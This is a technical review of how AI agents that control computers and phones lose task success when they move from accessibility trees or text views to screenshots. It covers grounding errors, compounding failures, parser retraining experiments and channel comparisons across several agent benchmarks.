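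This happened because the agents read the page one section at a time, without seeing the others. When given a list of options, they tended to pick something even in sections where no action was needed. They proposed an average of 3.9 actions for every five sections, and the last stage then had to find the right one. The grounding score did not reflect this problem because it covered only sections that contained a target.

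Zheng and colleagues found a similar tendency with numbered boxes. They examined 100 steps in which the model planned correctly but made the wrong match. In 54% of them, the target had no usable box or label, and the model made one up when it should have answered "NA".

On the payroll page, this could matter if someone had already approved Lindgren's payment and the row had disappeared. The agent should then stop and report that the row is missing. An agent that has only chosen from lists containing the answer has had no practice at stopping, and it may approve one of the two remaining payments. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes a way to turn video tutorials into training data, uses a more suitable format, in which the grounding model has to report whether the target is visible, along with a point and a confidence level.

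### How testing has changed since Mind2Web

One change has been to test agents on live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference answers. They put together 300 tasks on 136 live sites and had people judge the results. The best of six agents, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61%, although developers had been reporting close to 90% on an older live benchmark. A very simple agent that searched Google and opened a result completed 51% of a sample from the older benchmark, compared with 22% of a sample from the new one.

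Live testing lets errors accumulate as they would in real use, but it doesn't show whether an agent will transfer to a different observation channel, because each agent is tested in its own harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) includes runs of Claude Sonnet 4 on the same 300 tasks in two harnesses, and the model completed 40.0% in one and 36.7% in the other. If a developer changes the channel after testing, the score applies to a different set-up from the one deployed.

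Other researchers have tested grounding separately. *GlassGround* (2026) lists recent benchmarks that vary the target's position, the windows covering it, the page's layout and rendering, and the wording of the instruction. It adds a test on physical screens viewed through wearable cameras. An agent can do well on these benchmarks and still be unable to finish a task, which is a reason to measure both skills in the same agent, as *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) recommends. Its error analysis found that choosing an imagined or only similar-looking element was one of the main ways agents failed.

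### Identifiers that real software may not have

*HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent example, from hospital administration. It simulates a patient-record system, two insurers' portals and a fax system, and has 135 tasks, such as asking an insurer to authorise a treatment in advance. Each task has about 13 checks on average, and the agent has to pass all of them.

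The agent can receive a screenshot or an accessibility tree. In the tree, every interactive element has a `data-testid`, a stable label that developers put in a page's code so that automated tests can find the element. The agent can use these labels to choose what to click, and it could also infer what a control does from labels such as `login-button` and `download-auth-letter`, which appear as examples in its instructions. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that real patient-record and insurance systems don't usually expose such labels, and that frequent interface updates could hurt agents that depend on them.

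Claude Opus 4.6 had the same general guidance about the portals in each of these set-ups:

| Harness | Observation channel | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own | Accessibility tree with test identifiers | 51.9% |
| The benchmark's own | Screenshot | 14.8% |
| Anthropic's computer use tool | Screenshot | 36.3% |

A hospital that tested the agent only with the tree would expect it to complete about half its tasks. If the hospital's real software provided only screenshots, the agent might complete about one in seven with the same harness.

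Grounding explains only part of the 37-point gap. The tree covered the full page, so the agent rarely had to scroll. With the tree, the agent also had single commands for downloading and uploading files, which the screenshot command list lacked. Anthropic's own tooling closed more than half of the gap without using the tree. It improved most at filling in forms, where the share of checks passed rose from 23.4% to 88.9%. Much of the drop that seemed to come from using pixels therefore came from that particular harness.

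The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret. Bedi and colleagues trained the open model Qwen 3.5 on 100 of the tasks and tested it on the other 35. Its success rate rose by 23 points to 40%, 14 points above Claude Opus 4.6. To save money, they used the tree for both training and testing. The test tasks involved the same four systems and identifiers as the training tasks, much as in Mind2Web's cross-task set. The model may well have learned how authorisations and appeals work, which would be useful anywhere, but it may also have learned which identifiers to click, which would not help in software that has none.

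### How small misses multiply

A modest loss of grounding can be hard to spot in individual steps and still ruin most long tasks. Let $p$ be the chance that the plan for a step is right, and $g$ the chance that the agent then acts on the control it intended. If the steps are independent and any error is fatal, the chance of completing $N$ steps is

$$P = (p\,g)^N$$

Take an invented agent whose plans are right 98% of the time, on a task of 15 steps:

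| Grounding per step | Plan and grounding both right | All 15 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0% | 73.9% |
| 99.5% | 97.5% | 68.5% |
| 93% | 91.1% | 24.9% |

Suppose an agent's grounding accuracy is 99.5% with element IDs and 93% with screenshots. Switching to screenshots lowers its task success rate from about 68% to about 25%, even though its planning hasn't changed. A developer who watched ten of its screenshot clicks would see no misses nearly half the time.

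The independence assumption matters a great deal because real misses tend to cluster. An agent that can't locate a certain kind of icon will keep failing on it. Suppose all the misses fall in 7% of tasks, where the agent can't hit anything. Average grounding accuracy is still 93%, but the remaining tasks succeed at the planning-only rate, so overall success is 69%. Suppose instead that every 15-step task includes exactly one control that the agent can't hit. Average grounding accuracy is again about 93%, but the agent never completes a task. A developer therefore can't predict task success from average grounding accuracy without also knowing how the misses are distributed.

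Some evidence suggests that the formula underestimates success rates. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) chains together tasks that agents carry out by calling software directly, without a screen. For chains of 20 tasks, the predicted success rate assuming independence was 41.4%, but the observed rate was 74.4%. Part of that gap comes from the grading, which doesn't repeat every intermediate check in a long chain. The Mind2Web agent also did better than the formula predicts. It got 52.0% of steps right, which would mean succeeding less than 1% of the time on a task of typical length, about seven steps, but it got 5.2% of whole tasks right. Short tasks probably account for some of the difference.

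Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which is one reason *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula as only a baseline. In its model, a run can move from a clean state to a contaminated one, and from there either back to clean or on to failure. With illustrative numbers, long-run survival depends mainly on the repair rate. If the payroll agent repaired half of all misses without any penalty, its effective grounding would rise from 93% to 96.5%, and its success rate from 25% to 43%. Repairing nine in ten would raise success to 66%, nearly matching the version that uses element IDs. Good recovery could therefore hide poor grounding from anyone who looks only at completed tasks, though it wouldn't help with a payment that has already gone to the wrong person.

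It is doubtful that agents recover that well. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) collected 2,250 situations in which one of six computer-use agents had made a single error, then tested whether agents could correct it. Agents often missed errors of meaning, and the biggest obstacle to diagnosis was identifying which earlier step was at fault. A click that ticks the neighbouring box, unlike one that opens the wrong window, may leave no obvious sign. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports more encouraging results on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, where returning failed runs to a well-chosen earlier point and letting the agent continue produced measurable gains. This should help most with occasional slips, because an agent that can't recognise a control in a screenshot is likely to miss it again.

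### The planning may really have transferred

Good cross-website scores can still reflect real skill. Deng and colleagues found that their agents did about as well in new subject areas as on new sites in familiar ones. They suggested that language models may already know how to break such tasks down, and that the hard part is carrying out the steps on a particular site. On live websites, Zheng and colleagues' agent completed 51.1% of 90 tasks when a person matched its plans to the page, compared with 37.8% when it chose from a text list. Its model, GPT-4V, had no training on Mind2Web, so this is evidence that a model can plan on unfamiliar sites, but not that training on one channel carries over to another. Xu and Wang's phone agent is more direct evidence of that, because it kept much of its text-trained skill once they repaired its perception.

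Planning can also be the larger problem. In Röder and colleagues' tests, the best model in the standard set-up identified the right element at the planning stage only 70.2% of the time, so the remaining steps had gone wrong before the agent tried to ground anything. A developer with an agent like that might gain more by improving its planning than by making its clicks more accurate.

When an agent scores well with the accessibility tree, its planning and its ability to locate controls may both carry over to screenshots, or only the planning may, or the planning may have relied on something in the tree. A developer can distinguish these cases by running the same tasks in the same software with screenshots, and recording which control the agent meant to use separately from where it clicked. If the intended controls are right and the clicks land, both skills have carried over. If the intended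 controls are right but the clicks miss, especially on small or crowded controls, only the planning has carried over, and supplying the correct clicks should restore most of the lost success. If the agent now chooses the wrong controls, its planning probably depended on the tree.

A developer can check part of this without screenshots. In a benchmark like that of Bedi and colleagues, they could replace each identifier with a random string and rerun the agent on the tree. The agent could still click every element by name, so a drop in success would mean it had been using the identifiers to work out what the controls do. The developer could also delete the correct control from some pages and count how often the agent stops instead of choosing another.

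## What happens when a policy trained on text has to act on screenshots?

Xu and Wang ran a version of this test on a phone agent. The agent learned its tasks from lists of the elements on the screen. It then attempted new instances of the same tasks from screenshots, which a screen parser turned into lists. Its success rate fell from 87.5% to 43.0%. Most of the loss came from the parser's mistakes. The researchers recovered most of the loss by retraining the parser on about 2,000 screenshots, without changing the agent.

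### The phone and the text view

The tasks run on a platform, described in *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), that imitates 28 Android apps in a web browser, including Chinese-language versions of WeChat and Alipay. The platform keeps all the apps' data in a structured form, so a program can reset the simulated phone before each attempt and check afterwards whether, say, the agent deleted the right alarm.

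Agents on this platform normally get only screenshots. Xu and Wang added a second observation channel, the *text view*, which has one line for each visible element. An invented example in roughly their format might be:

```
[1] text "Alarms" black bold (42,73,180,95)
[2] text "07:30" black (42,140,210,179)
[3] switch on green (850,146,940,175)
```

The numbers in brackets at the end give the element's box, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 both horizontally and vertically. The list runs from the top of the screen to the bottom, and from left to right within each row. The text view leaves out hidden labels and doesn't mark what is clickable. As a check, the researchers hid each listed element in turn on 240 screens and compared the screenshots. Hiding the element left the screenshot unchanged for only 10 of 10,571 elements, all of them in a weather app that the study doesn't use.

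This experiment is unusually clean because the main change for the policy is that the list of elements contains errors and comes in a different order. A change of channel can alter the format, the information and the actions, but here the screenshot contains nearly everything in the text view, the parser turns it into a list in the same format, and the agent still acts by naming an element in the list. The harness then taps the box that the parser gave for that element, so the policy never has to produce coordinates, which is the harder change that Chen and colleagues had in mind.

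The policy is Qwen3-8B, an open, text-only language model. It first learned to imitate 221 successful scripted demonstrations, which produced the study's *start policy*. It then went through two rounds of practice, in which it attempted tasks and trained on the attempts that succeeded. The parser is Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that accepts images, and it works from screenshots at half their normal width and height. Practising in text is attractive because an attempt on screenshots took about seven times as much computing time.

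The tasks, such as deleting an alarm or checking a balance, come from 29 templates in 9 apps. The main test uses 12 new instances of each template, or 348 in all, and averages results over two policies trained with different random seeds. Both policies were trained on every kind of task in the test, so a failure on screenshots is unlikely to mean that they hadn't learned how to do the task.

### How much success the agent lost

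To collect screenshots for training, the researchers ran the start policy with the parser and saved 2,004 screenshots, each with its true text view. They then compared five ways of training the policy:

- *Clean-text practice* uses the correct text view and no screenshots.
- *Generic-noise practice* adds random errors at rates the researchers guessed in advance.
- *Rate-matched-noise practice* adds random errors at the rates they measured for the real parser.
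- *Direct screenshot training* has the policy practise on the real parser's output.
- *Combined training* spends half the screenshots on measuring the noise and also trains on screenshots directly.

| Training | Screenshots used | Success in text | Success on screenshots | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0 | 87.5% | 43.0% | 44.5 |
| Generic noise | 0 | 83.3% | 49.6% | 33.8 |
| Rate-matched noise | 2,000 | 82.6% | 52.0% | 30.6 |
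| Direct screenshot training | 2,000 | 86.6% | 55.6% | 31.0 |
| Combined | 2,000 | 85.3% | 55.9% | 29.5 |

All five methods left a *text-to-pixels gap* of at least 29.5 points, even the ones that had already spent screenshots on the problem.

The loss was uneven across tasks. The clean-text policy opened the WeChat blacklist every time, whether it was given text or screenshots. When it had to message a particular person in Tencent Meeting, a video-call app, it succeeded every time with text and never with screenshots. An average grounding score does not show this kind of clustered failure.

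Before any training, Qwen3-8B did about equally well in both channels, completing 21.0% of the tasks in text and 23.0% on screenshots. Training on clean text then added about 66 points in text but only 20 on screenshots. By this rough measure, less than a third of the improvement carried over to screenshots.

On the same platform, Wu and colleagues trained a small model on screenshots of the simulated apps and then ran it on a real phone, so the apps changed while the observation channel stayed the same. On 59 tasks, training raised success by 42.8 points in simulation and 40.7 points on the phone. The comparison between the two experiments is loose, because Wu and colleagues used a different model and picked mainly tasks that the trained model could already do in simulation. Still, moving from simulated apps to real ones seems to have hurt that agent's performance much less than moving from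 text to screenshots hurt this one's.

### Misread content and unfamiliar order

Xu and Wang count an element as *misread* if the parser omits it or gets its text or state wrong. The *element error rate*, the share of elements misread, was 25.6% on 1,007 screenshots excluded from all training. Missing elements made up 86% of those errors.

The parser's element order also differed from the text view's on 76.6% of screenshots, even though its prompt specifies top to bottom and left to right. For example, where the screen has a row of icons with labels underneath, the text view lists all the icons and then all the labels, while the parser pairs each icon with its label.

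To find out how much each problem costs, the researchers gave the start policy lists with correct or misread elements, in either order. They produced the misreads with a simulator that replays the parser's recorded mistakes. These are the success rates on 93 new instances, with four attempts at each:

| | Order of the text view | Order of the parser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct elements | 88.7% | 66.9% |
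| Misread elements | 41.7% | 36.6% |

Misreads alone lowered success by 47.0 points and order alone lowered it by 21.8, but together they lowered it by 52.1, less than the sum of 68.8. Some overlap is inevitable because an attempt that has already failed from a missing button can't fail again from a confusing order. If the two problems had acted independently, success with both would have been about 31%. Actual success was higher, so the problems overlapped slightly more than that.

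Listing the correct elements in random order cut success to about 24%, even though every line includes the element's position. The study doesn't explain why, but a policy that has seen thousands of lists in one order has probably learned shortcuts, such as expecting a value on the line after its label.

Training on screenshots didn't fix this. After training, all five kinds of policy still lost at least 11.4 points when they got the correct elements in the parser's order. Sorting the parser's output by position is easy, but it raised the clean-text policy's success only from 43.0% to 48.3%, a difference within the margin of error. This fits the table, where restoring the order gains 5.1 points if the misreads remain. A developer who fixed only the order might wrongly conclude that order hardly matters.

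These figures are approximate. The simulator's overall success rate of 36.6% is close to the policy's 35.5% with the real parser on the same instances, but the two rates differ more on individual tasks.

### The same elements go wrong again

The parser's error rate was 25.6%, and it mostly misread the same elements each time rather than slipping at random. When it misread an element in one attempt, it misread the same element in another attempt 73.2% of the time, compared with the 30.9% expected if errors at the same rate were independent. On new task instances, 93.2% of its errors fell on elements that it had already misread in the saved screenshots, although these made up only 36% of what it had to read. When it got the same piece of text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text in 98.9% of cases.

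Two other models showed the same pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which is twice the size of the first model, misreads recurred 77.7% of the time, compared with the 24.9% expected if errors were independent. For InternVL3-8B, from another model family, the figures were 89.7% and 77.6%. The gap is smaller for InternVL3-8B because it missed most elements, so even independent errors would often have fallen on the same element twice.

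Recurring errors also make retrying less useful. A second attempt will often succeed if the parser misses buttons at random, but if it always misses the same button, the agent will keep failing unless it finds another route.

Researchers on driverless cars had already found that the pattern of perception errors can matter more than their rate. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) made a simulated car intermittently lose sight of the vehicle ahead. The longest unbroken gap in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames in which the car detected the vehicle. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a crash even when it detected the vehicle in relatively few frames.

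### Practising with random errors

Rate-matched noise borrows from *domain randomization*, a robotics technique that varies the training data widely in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm.

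For the phone agent, Xu and Wang sorted elements into categories by features such as role, text length, size and position, and measured how often the parser missed or garbled elements in each category. During practice, they randomly dropped or garbled elements at those rates, with new draws for each attempt. The overall error rates were about right, but the simulated errors fell on the wrong elements. On one screen shown in the paper, 19 of the 24 simulated misreads fell on elements that the real parser had never misread.

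Policies that practised this way completed 52.0% of tasks on screenshots, compared with 55.6% for direct screenshot training. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 10.1 points worse to 3.4 points better, so the study does not establish which method is better. Generic noise, which needed no screenshots, reached 49.6%. That difference was also within the margin of error, so measuring the error rates did not demonstrably help. Some noise may well be useful, since policies trained with measured and generic noise did better than those trained on clean text, by 9.1 and 6.6 points respectively, but neither gain was statistically significant.

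The researchers' explanation, that random noise doesn't reproduce which elements the parser misreads, is plausible. With random noise, the agent trains on its successful attempts, which are likely to be those where the noise left the button it needed intact. It then learns the ordinary route through the task, which doesn't help when the real parser always misses that button.

But the experiment doesn't isolate this explanation. The noisy lists were always in the order of the text view, so the agent had no practice with the parser's order either. A direct test would compare random noise with noise that recurs on the right elements. The researchers had built a simulator that could supply recurring errors, but it failed a test they had set in advance, so they didn't train a policy in it.

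### Predicting which tasks will fail

That test measured *predictivity*, which is how well success in a simulated setup predicts success in the real one. Kadian, Truong and colleagues introduced the idea in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019). They scanned a real room into a simulator, ran nine navigation models both in the scan and on a robot, and correlated the two sets of success rates. Under the settings of a public competition, the correlation was only 0.18. Some of the models had learned to slide along walls, which the simulator allowed, but the real robot stopped when it touched one. Switching off sliding in the simulator raised the correlation to 0.844.

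Xu and Wang keep the policy fixed and calculate the correlation across tasks. If $p_k$ is the policy's success rate on task template $k$ in a practice environment, and $r_k$ is its success rate on other instances of that template with the real parser, then predictivity is the Pearson correlation

$$M = \frac{\sum_k (p_k - \bar p)(r_k - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (p_k - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2}}$$

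where $\bar p$ and $\bar r$ are the averages over the 29 templates. A value near 1 means that the tasks that fail in practice are the ones that fail on screenshots. Even the real setup doesn't predict itself perfectly, because the instances differ and the results vary by chance. Comparing two real runs gives the ceiling.

| Practice environment | Predictivity | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.25 | 88.7% |
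| Generic noise | 0.48 | 44.6% |
| Rate-matched noise | 0.62 | 33.9% |
| Replayed misreads, parser's order | 0.69 | 36.6% |
| Replayed misreads, text-view order | 0.70 | 41.7% |
| Real parser, second run | 0.90 | 35.5% |

Rate-matched noise came within two points of the real average but was much worse at predicting which tasks would fail, so a developer who compared only the averages would have mistaken it for an excellent imitation.

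A simulator can also underestimate success. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes in a simulator to train robots, simulated and real success had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 across policies, yet simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low. A constant offset doesn't affect correlation, so a developer needs to compare average success as well. A high correlation doesn't guarantee the right ranking either, so *SimFoundry* (2026), another robotics project, also reports how badly the simulator misorders policies.

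The phone agent's values are imprecise because there are only 29 templates. The interval for the difference between 0.70 and the ceiling runs from almost zero to 0.46, so the replayed misreads might be nearly as good as a second real run, or much worse. The version with the parser's order missed the 0.76 threshold fixed in advance. An earlier version of the simulator had failed a similar test.

### Retraining the parser

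Instead of making practice resemble the parser, *reader alignment* makes the parser resemble practice. "Reader" is the study's word for the screen parser. The method is ordinary supervised training:

1. Take the saved screenshots and pair each with its true text view.
2. Train the parser to produce that text view from the screenshot, with the same content in the same order.
3. Use the new parser with the existing policy.

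The researchers froze the model's image encoder and trained a small set of weights added to the rest of the model. Training took 93 minutes on one graphics processor. A similar idea had worked in robotics. *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (2018) translates real camera images into a standard simulated style before a grasping policy receives them. With this method, the robot grasped 70% of unfamiliar objects without any real-world training.

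On the 1,007 screenshots kept out of training, retraining cut the element error rate from 25.6% to 1.6%. The clean-text policy's success on screenshots rose from 43.0% to 80.9%, which closed 85% of the text-to-pixels gap. Training the policy directly on the same number of screenshots had given 55.6%. Retraining's advantage over direct training, about 25 points here, was 27.6 and 26.6 points on two other sets of instances.

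The same parser also helped policies trained in other ways. The start policy, trained only to imitate demonstrations, went from 40.5% to 75.9%. The policy trained with rate-matched noise reached 76.0%, and the one trained directly on screenshots reached 78.2%. Once the parser was accurate, the training method made little difference. The parser didn't help untrained Qwen3-8B, which had no skill from text training to recover.

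Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) had found a similar pattern in *ALFWorld*, a simulated household in which an agent learned chores as a text game. In rooms it had trained in, the agent's success fell from 40% in text to 19% when an object detector described camera images for it. In new rooms, success fell from 35% to 10%. With perfect perception and navigation, it recovered to 37% in familiar rooms and 26% in new ones. Some of that recovery came from the navigation, which wasn't a factor in the phone experiment.

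### Was it a fair comparison?

Counting screenshots makes the contest look more even than it was. Each screenshot gave the parser a complete list of correct elements to learn from, while direct training learned only from attempts that succeeded. In its first round, that meant 41 attempts. The researchers therefore tried several other uses of the same screenshots, and some alternatives that needed none:

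| Method | Screenshots used | Success on screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Original parser, clean-text policy | 0 | 43.0% |
| Parser twice the size, full-size screenshots | 0 | 48.9% |
| Direct training of the policy | 2,000 | 55.6% |
| Direct training of the policy, two more rounds | 4,000 | 63.6% |
| Retrained parser | 500 | 63.4% |
| Policy adapted with the same labels | 2,000 | 67.2% |
| Lookup table of saved screens | 2,000 | 69.4% |
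| Retrained parser | 2,000 | 80.9% |

A larger parser was a poor substitute for retraining. On half-size screenshots, Qwen3-VL-8B misread 15.6% of elements, compared with 25.6% for the smaller model, but the agent's success rate didn't measurably improve. The extra elements it read correctly may not have mattered for the tasks. After retraining on the same screenshots, the success rate with the larger parser was 76.0%, about the same as with the smaller one.

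The fairest test adapts the policy with the same labels. The clean-text policy acted as a privileged teacher, choosing actions from the true text view, and the student learned to choose the same actions from the original parser's faulty list. This gained 24.3 points, but retraining the parser gained 13.6 more.

A likely reason is that the student can't select a button that isn't on its list. The researchers discarded about 12% of the teacher's actions on elements because the parser had missed the target, so the student had no examples of what to do in those cases. The parser can learn to list a missing button because the button is still visible in the screenshot, but a policy that receives only the list can't recover it. The researchers suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

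The size of the advantage is less certain than the headline figure suggests. The researchers trained the parser with three random seeds, and the agent's success rates were 80.9%, 76.3% and 73.9%. They chose the first run as the main result before training the others, and it turned out to be the best. All three runs clearly beat training the policy directly. Their leads over the adapted policy were 13.6, 9.1 and 6.7 points, and the test didn't confirm the 9.1-point lead.

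With the retrained parser, 133 of 696 attempts still failed. In 67, the first problem was a misread element or an unfamiliar order. In the other 66, the policy also failed the same task in text, so better perception probably wouldn't have helped.

### Where the result might not hold

The researchers picked the parser partly because it made enough mistakes to study. Their rule required a parser to lower a scripted policy's success by at least 15 points. The larger parser on full-size screenshots lowered it by only 13.9, so they switched to the smaller one on half-size screenshots. They disclose that they revised the scoring twice after seeing results, and that the switch depended on the second revision and on a change in how they measured that drop. The 44.5-point gap therefore isn't an estimate of what a typical developer would lose, though the weak parser doesn't fully explain it, since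 the trained policy still lost 38.6 points with the larger one. Both parsers are small open models, and the study doesn't test whether a much stronger one would leave any gap worth fixing.

The simulated apps also make the problem easier than it would be on real phones. The platform draws the same screen identically every time, so 36.9% of the screens in the main test were exact copies of screenshots the parser had trained on. This let the lookup table recover 70% of the gain from retraining by returning the stored text view for exact copies and the original parser's sorted output for everything else.

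The evidence is mixed on how much the retrained parser depends on such copies. Its error rate was only 2.9% on screens whose text view it had never seen in training. In attempts where more than two thirds of the screens were new, the agent succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 39.7% for direct training. But removing every training screenshot that recurred in earlier test runs left only 319, and with a parser trained on those, the agent succeeded 56.2% of the time, no better than direct training. That could be due to the missing copies or to the smaller training set. On screenshots that neither had seen, this parser made about as many errors as one trained on 250 ordinary screenshots, which suggests that the size of the set was at least part of the problem.

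New apps are a more serious difficulty. The researchers retrained one version of the parser without screenshots of WeChat and another without screenshots of Clock, then tested each on the app left out of its training set. The element error rate fell from 26.3% to 7.6%, but task success was 70.4%, compared with 73.6% for the original parser. When the training set included screenshots of those apps, task success was 94.0%. The experiment used only nine task templates, so it could have missed a moderate gain or loss, but there is no evidence yet that retraining the parser on some apps helps an agent complete tasks in others.

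Results from real apps were similar. AndroidControl is a collection of recorded demonstrations on Android apps, with a screenshot and an accessibility tree for each step. The researchers retrained the parser on 2,001 of its screenshots, from 140 apps. Misreads recurred there too, in 58.3% of cases, compared with 34.8% for independent errors. But retraining lowered the error rate only from 36.7% to 27.5%, and not at all on the 13 test apps missing from the training set. Some apparent errors came from the labels, because the tree often gave text a box as wide as the whole row, and the scoring then counted a correct reading as a miss. Recordings can't respond to an agent's actions, so this part of the study didn't measure task success.

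On a real phone, the training labels would probably have to come from accessibility trees or from people, and either source could leave elements out. To test the effect of such gaps, the researchers deleted a random 25% of the elements from the simulated platform's labels and retrained the parser. The retrained parser misread 12.3% of elements, less than half the original rate, but the agent's success rate fell to 22.1%, about half its rate with the original parser. The new parser missed fewer elements overall, but it missed 22.5% of those the policy had used in successful attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original parser. A developer who tracked only the element error rate would have mistaken the new parser for a large improvement.

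## How much does the same model's success change with the channel?

Xu and Wang measured their text-to-pixels gap with one small agent and a parser they chose partly for its mistakes. Four other groups have run a wider range of models on fixed sets of tasks while changing the observation channel. Most of the models completed more tasks with an accessibility tree than with screenshots alone, and several at least doubled their success rate.

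The largest benchmark, *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), has 1,756 tasks on six business programs, such as systems for customer records and IT equipment. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) tested one open model on 358 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 181 Windows tasks, most of which involve several applications. *SCIENCEBOARD* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 169 tasks in scientific software, including a protein viewer and a planetarium program.

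The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and includes only some of the models from the last benchmark. A dash means the comparison has no result for that channel.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | Screenshot | Tree | Screenshot and tree | Set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntWorld | 1,756 in the benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, untrained on the tasks | 10.7 | 27.2 | 22.3 | – |
| EntWorld | as above | The same, after imitation | 15.3 | 33.2 | 48.2 | – |
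| EntWorld | as above | The same, after reinforcement learning | 15.6 | 35.2 | 53.7 | – |
| OSWorld | 358 | Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.0 | 15.6 (20.7 restructured) | – | – |
| WindowsWorld | 181 | Gemini 3 Flash | 17.1 | – | 20.4 | 13.8 |
| WindowsWorld | 181 | Gemini 3 Pro | 8.3 | – | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| WindowsWorld | 181 | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.6 | – | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| WindowsWorld | 181 | GPT-5.2 | 1.8 | – | 1.1 | 0.6 |
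| WindowsWorld | 181 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ScienceBoard | 169 | GPT-5 | 9.2 | – | 24.2 | – |
| ScienceBoard | 169 | GPT-4o | 1.6 | 7.1 | 14.4 | 4.2 |
| ScienceBoard | 169 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| ScienceBoard | 169 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 12.9 | 4.3 | 11.7 | 6.4 |

The percentages aren't comparable between benchmarks. The EntWorld and ScienceBoard figures are simple averages over six programs or subject areas, so a small group of tasks counts as much as a large one. On OSWorld, a task counted as completed if either of two attempts succeeded.

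Some of the WindowsWorld differences are also less reliable than they look. Gemini 3 Flash gained only six tasks from the tree, completing 31 with screenshots and 37 with the tree added. It completed 25 with set-of-marks. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have gained more from the tree, but its results with the tree are consistent with a total of 149 tasks instead of 181, and the missing tasks might have been harder or easier than the rest.

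GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed almost no tasks on any channel, so their scores can't show how much the channel matters. The harness may partly explain these low scores. Li and colleagues had every model write its clicks as code for PyAutoGUI, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. In Bedi and colleagues' hospital tasks, switching to Anthropic's own tool more than doubled Claude's success rate with screenshots.

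### The one comparison that changes the training too

A model may do worse on one channel simply because that channel is harder or contains less information, so a difference between two channels isn't enough to show a mismatch. The EntWorld rows are more useful because they compare the same model before and after training.

Mo and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-32B to imitate successful runs, then used reinforcement learning. Together, the two stages raised its success rate by 31.4 points when it received both the tree and screenshots. The gain was 8.0 points with the tree alone, about a quarter as large, and 4.9 points with screenshots alone, about a sixth as large. The reinforcement learning stage contributed 5.5 points of the gain with both inputs, but only 0.3 points with screenshots alone.

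Training also reversed which channel worked better. The original model did better with the tree alone than with the tree and a screenshot together, but the trained model scored 18.5 points higher with both.

After training, the agent's success rate in EspoCRM, the customer-record program, rose from 33.4% to 70.0% with both inputs but fell from 13.8% to 5.2% with screenshots alone. In ZenTao, a project-management program, success with both inputs rose from 5.5% to 56.1%. All three versions of the model did better there with screenshots alone than with the tree alone, so which single channel is better depends on the program as well as the model.

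This pattern would arise if the training examples contained both inputs and the agent learned to rely on having them together. Missing information probably also explains some of it. Mo and colleagues point out that business programs often have incomplete trees, and a task that needs one fact from the tree and another from the screenshot is impossible with either alone. But missing information can't explain why the agent got worse at using screenshots in EspoCRM, since the screenshots were as informative after training as before.

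Agents in EntWorld normally specify actions by element ID. If the agent had to do this from a bare screenshot, which shows no IDs, some of its failures were unrelated to how well it understood the image. Training another copy of the model on screenshots alone would help separate these explanations. If that copy's success rate were much higher than 15.6%, most of the shortfall would be due to a training mismatch.

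### A dialog that defeated two channels

Takeshita and colleagues describe a task on a flight-booking page where a privacy dialog covers the form. The dialog is *modal*, meaning that the rest of the page won't respond until the user deals with it. The same model, Qwen3-VL-32B, failed on two channels for different reasons:

- With screenshots, the agent noticed the dialog but clicked in the wrong places. It kept missing until it ran out of steps.
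- With the *linearised tree*, which lists the elements one after another, the agent tried to use the booking form. The dialog's buttons and the form's fields appeared in the same list, with nothing to show which were in front.

The screenshot contained the necessary information, but the agent couldn't work out where to click. The tree gave it positions to click but didn't show that the dialog was blocking the page.

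The researchers then restructured the tree with hand-written rules. One group of rules detects dialogs by comparing the current tree with the previous one. If new elements have appeared while the rest of the screen is unchanged, the rules classify them as a dialog. This comparison can show which elements are new, information that is missing from any single tree. The rules also check for words such as "cookie".

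Another group of rules removes duplicates and elements outside the window, and shortens long paragraphs. It also replaces each element's top-left corner and size with its centre. For a switch 40 pixels wide and 20 high with its corner at (600, 400), the new tree gives the centre, (620, 410), which the agent would have to calculate from the original tree. The remaining rules sort the elements by position and group them into regions, such as the application launcher and the main content.

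With this version, the agent found the dialog and first tried to close it. When that failed, it turned on the required switches, confirmed its choices and completed the task.

The researchers picked this one case to illustrate their method, so it is weak evidence of how often dialogs cause trouble. Across all 358 tasks, the restructured tree raised the number completed from about 56 to 74. It also used only 22% as many tokens, but the shorter length doesn't seem to explain the gain. Removing redundant text alone left success at 15.6%, and a different method, which had a small language model select the relevant lines, got 15.1%. Detecting dialogs alone or grouping elements alone gave 13.4%, slightly worse than the original tree, and success rose only when all three changes were combined.

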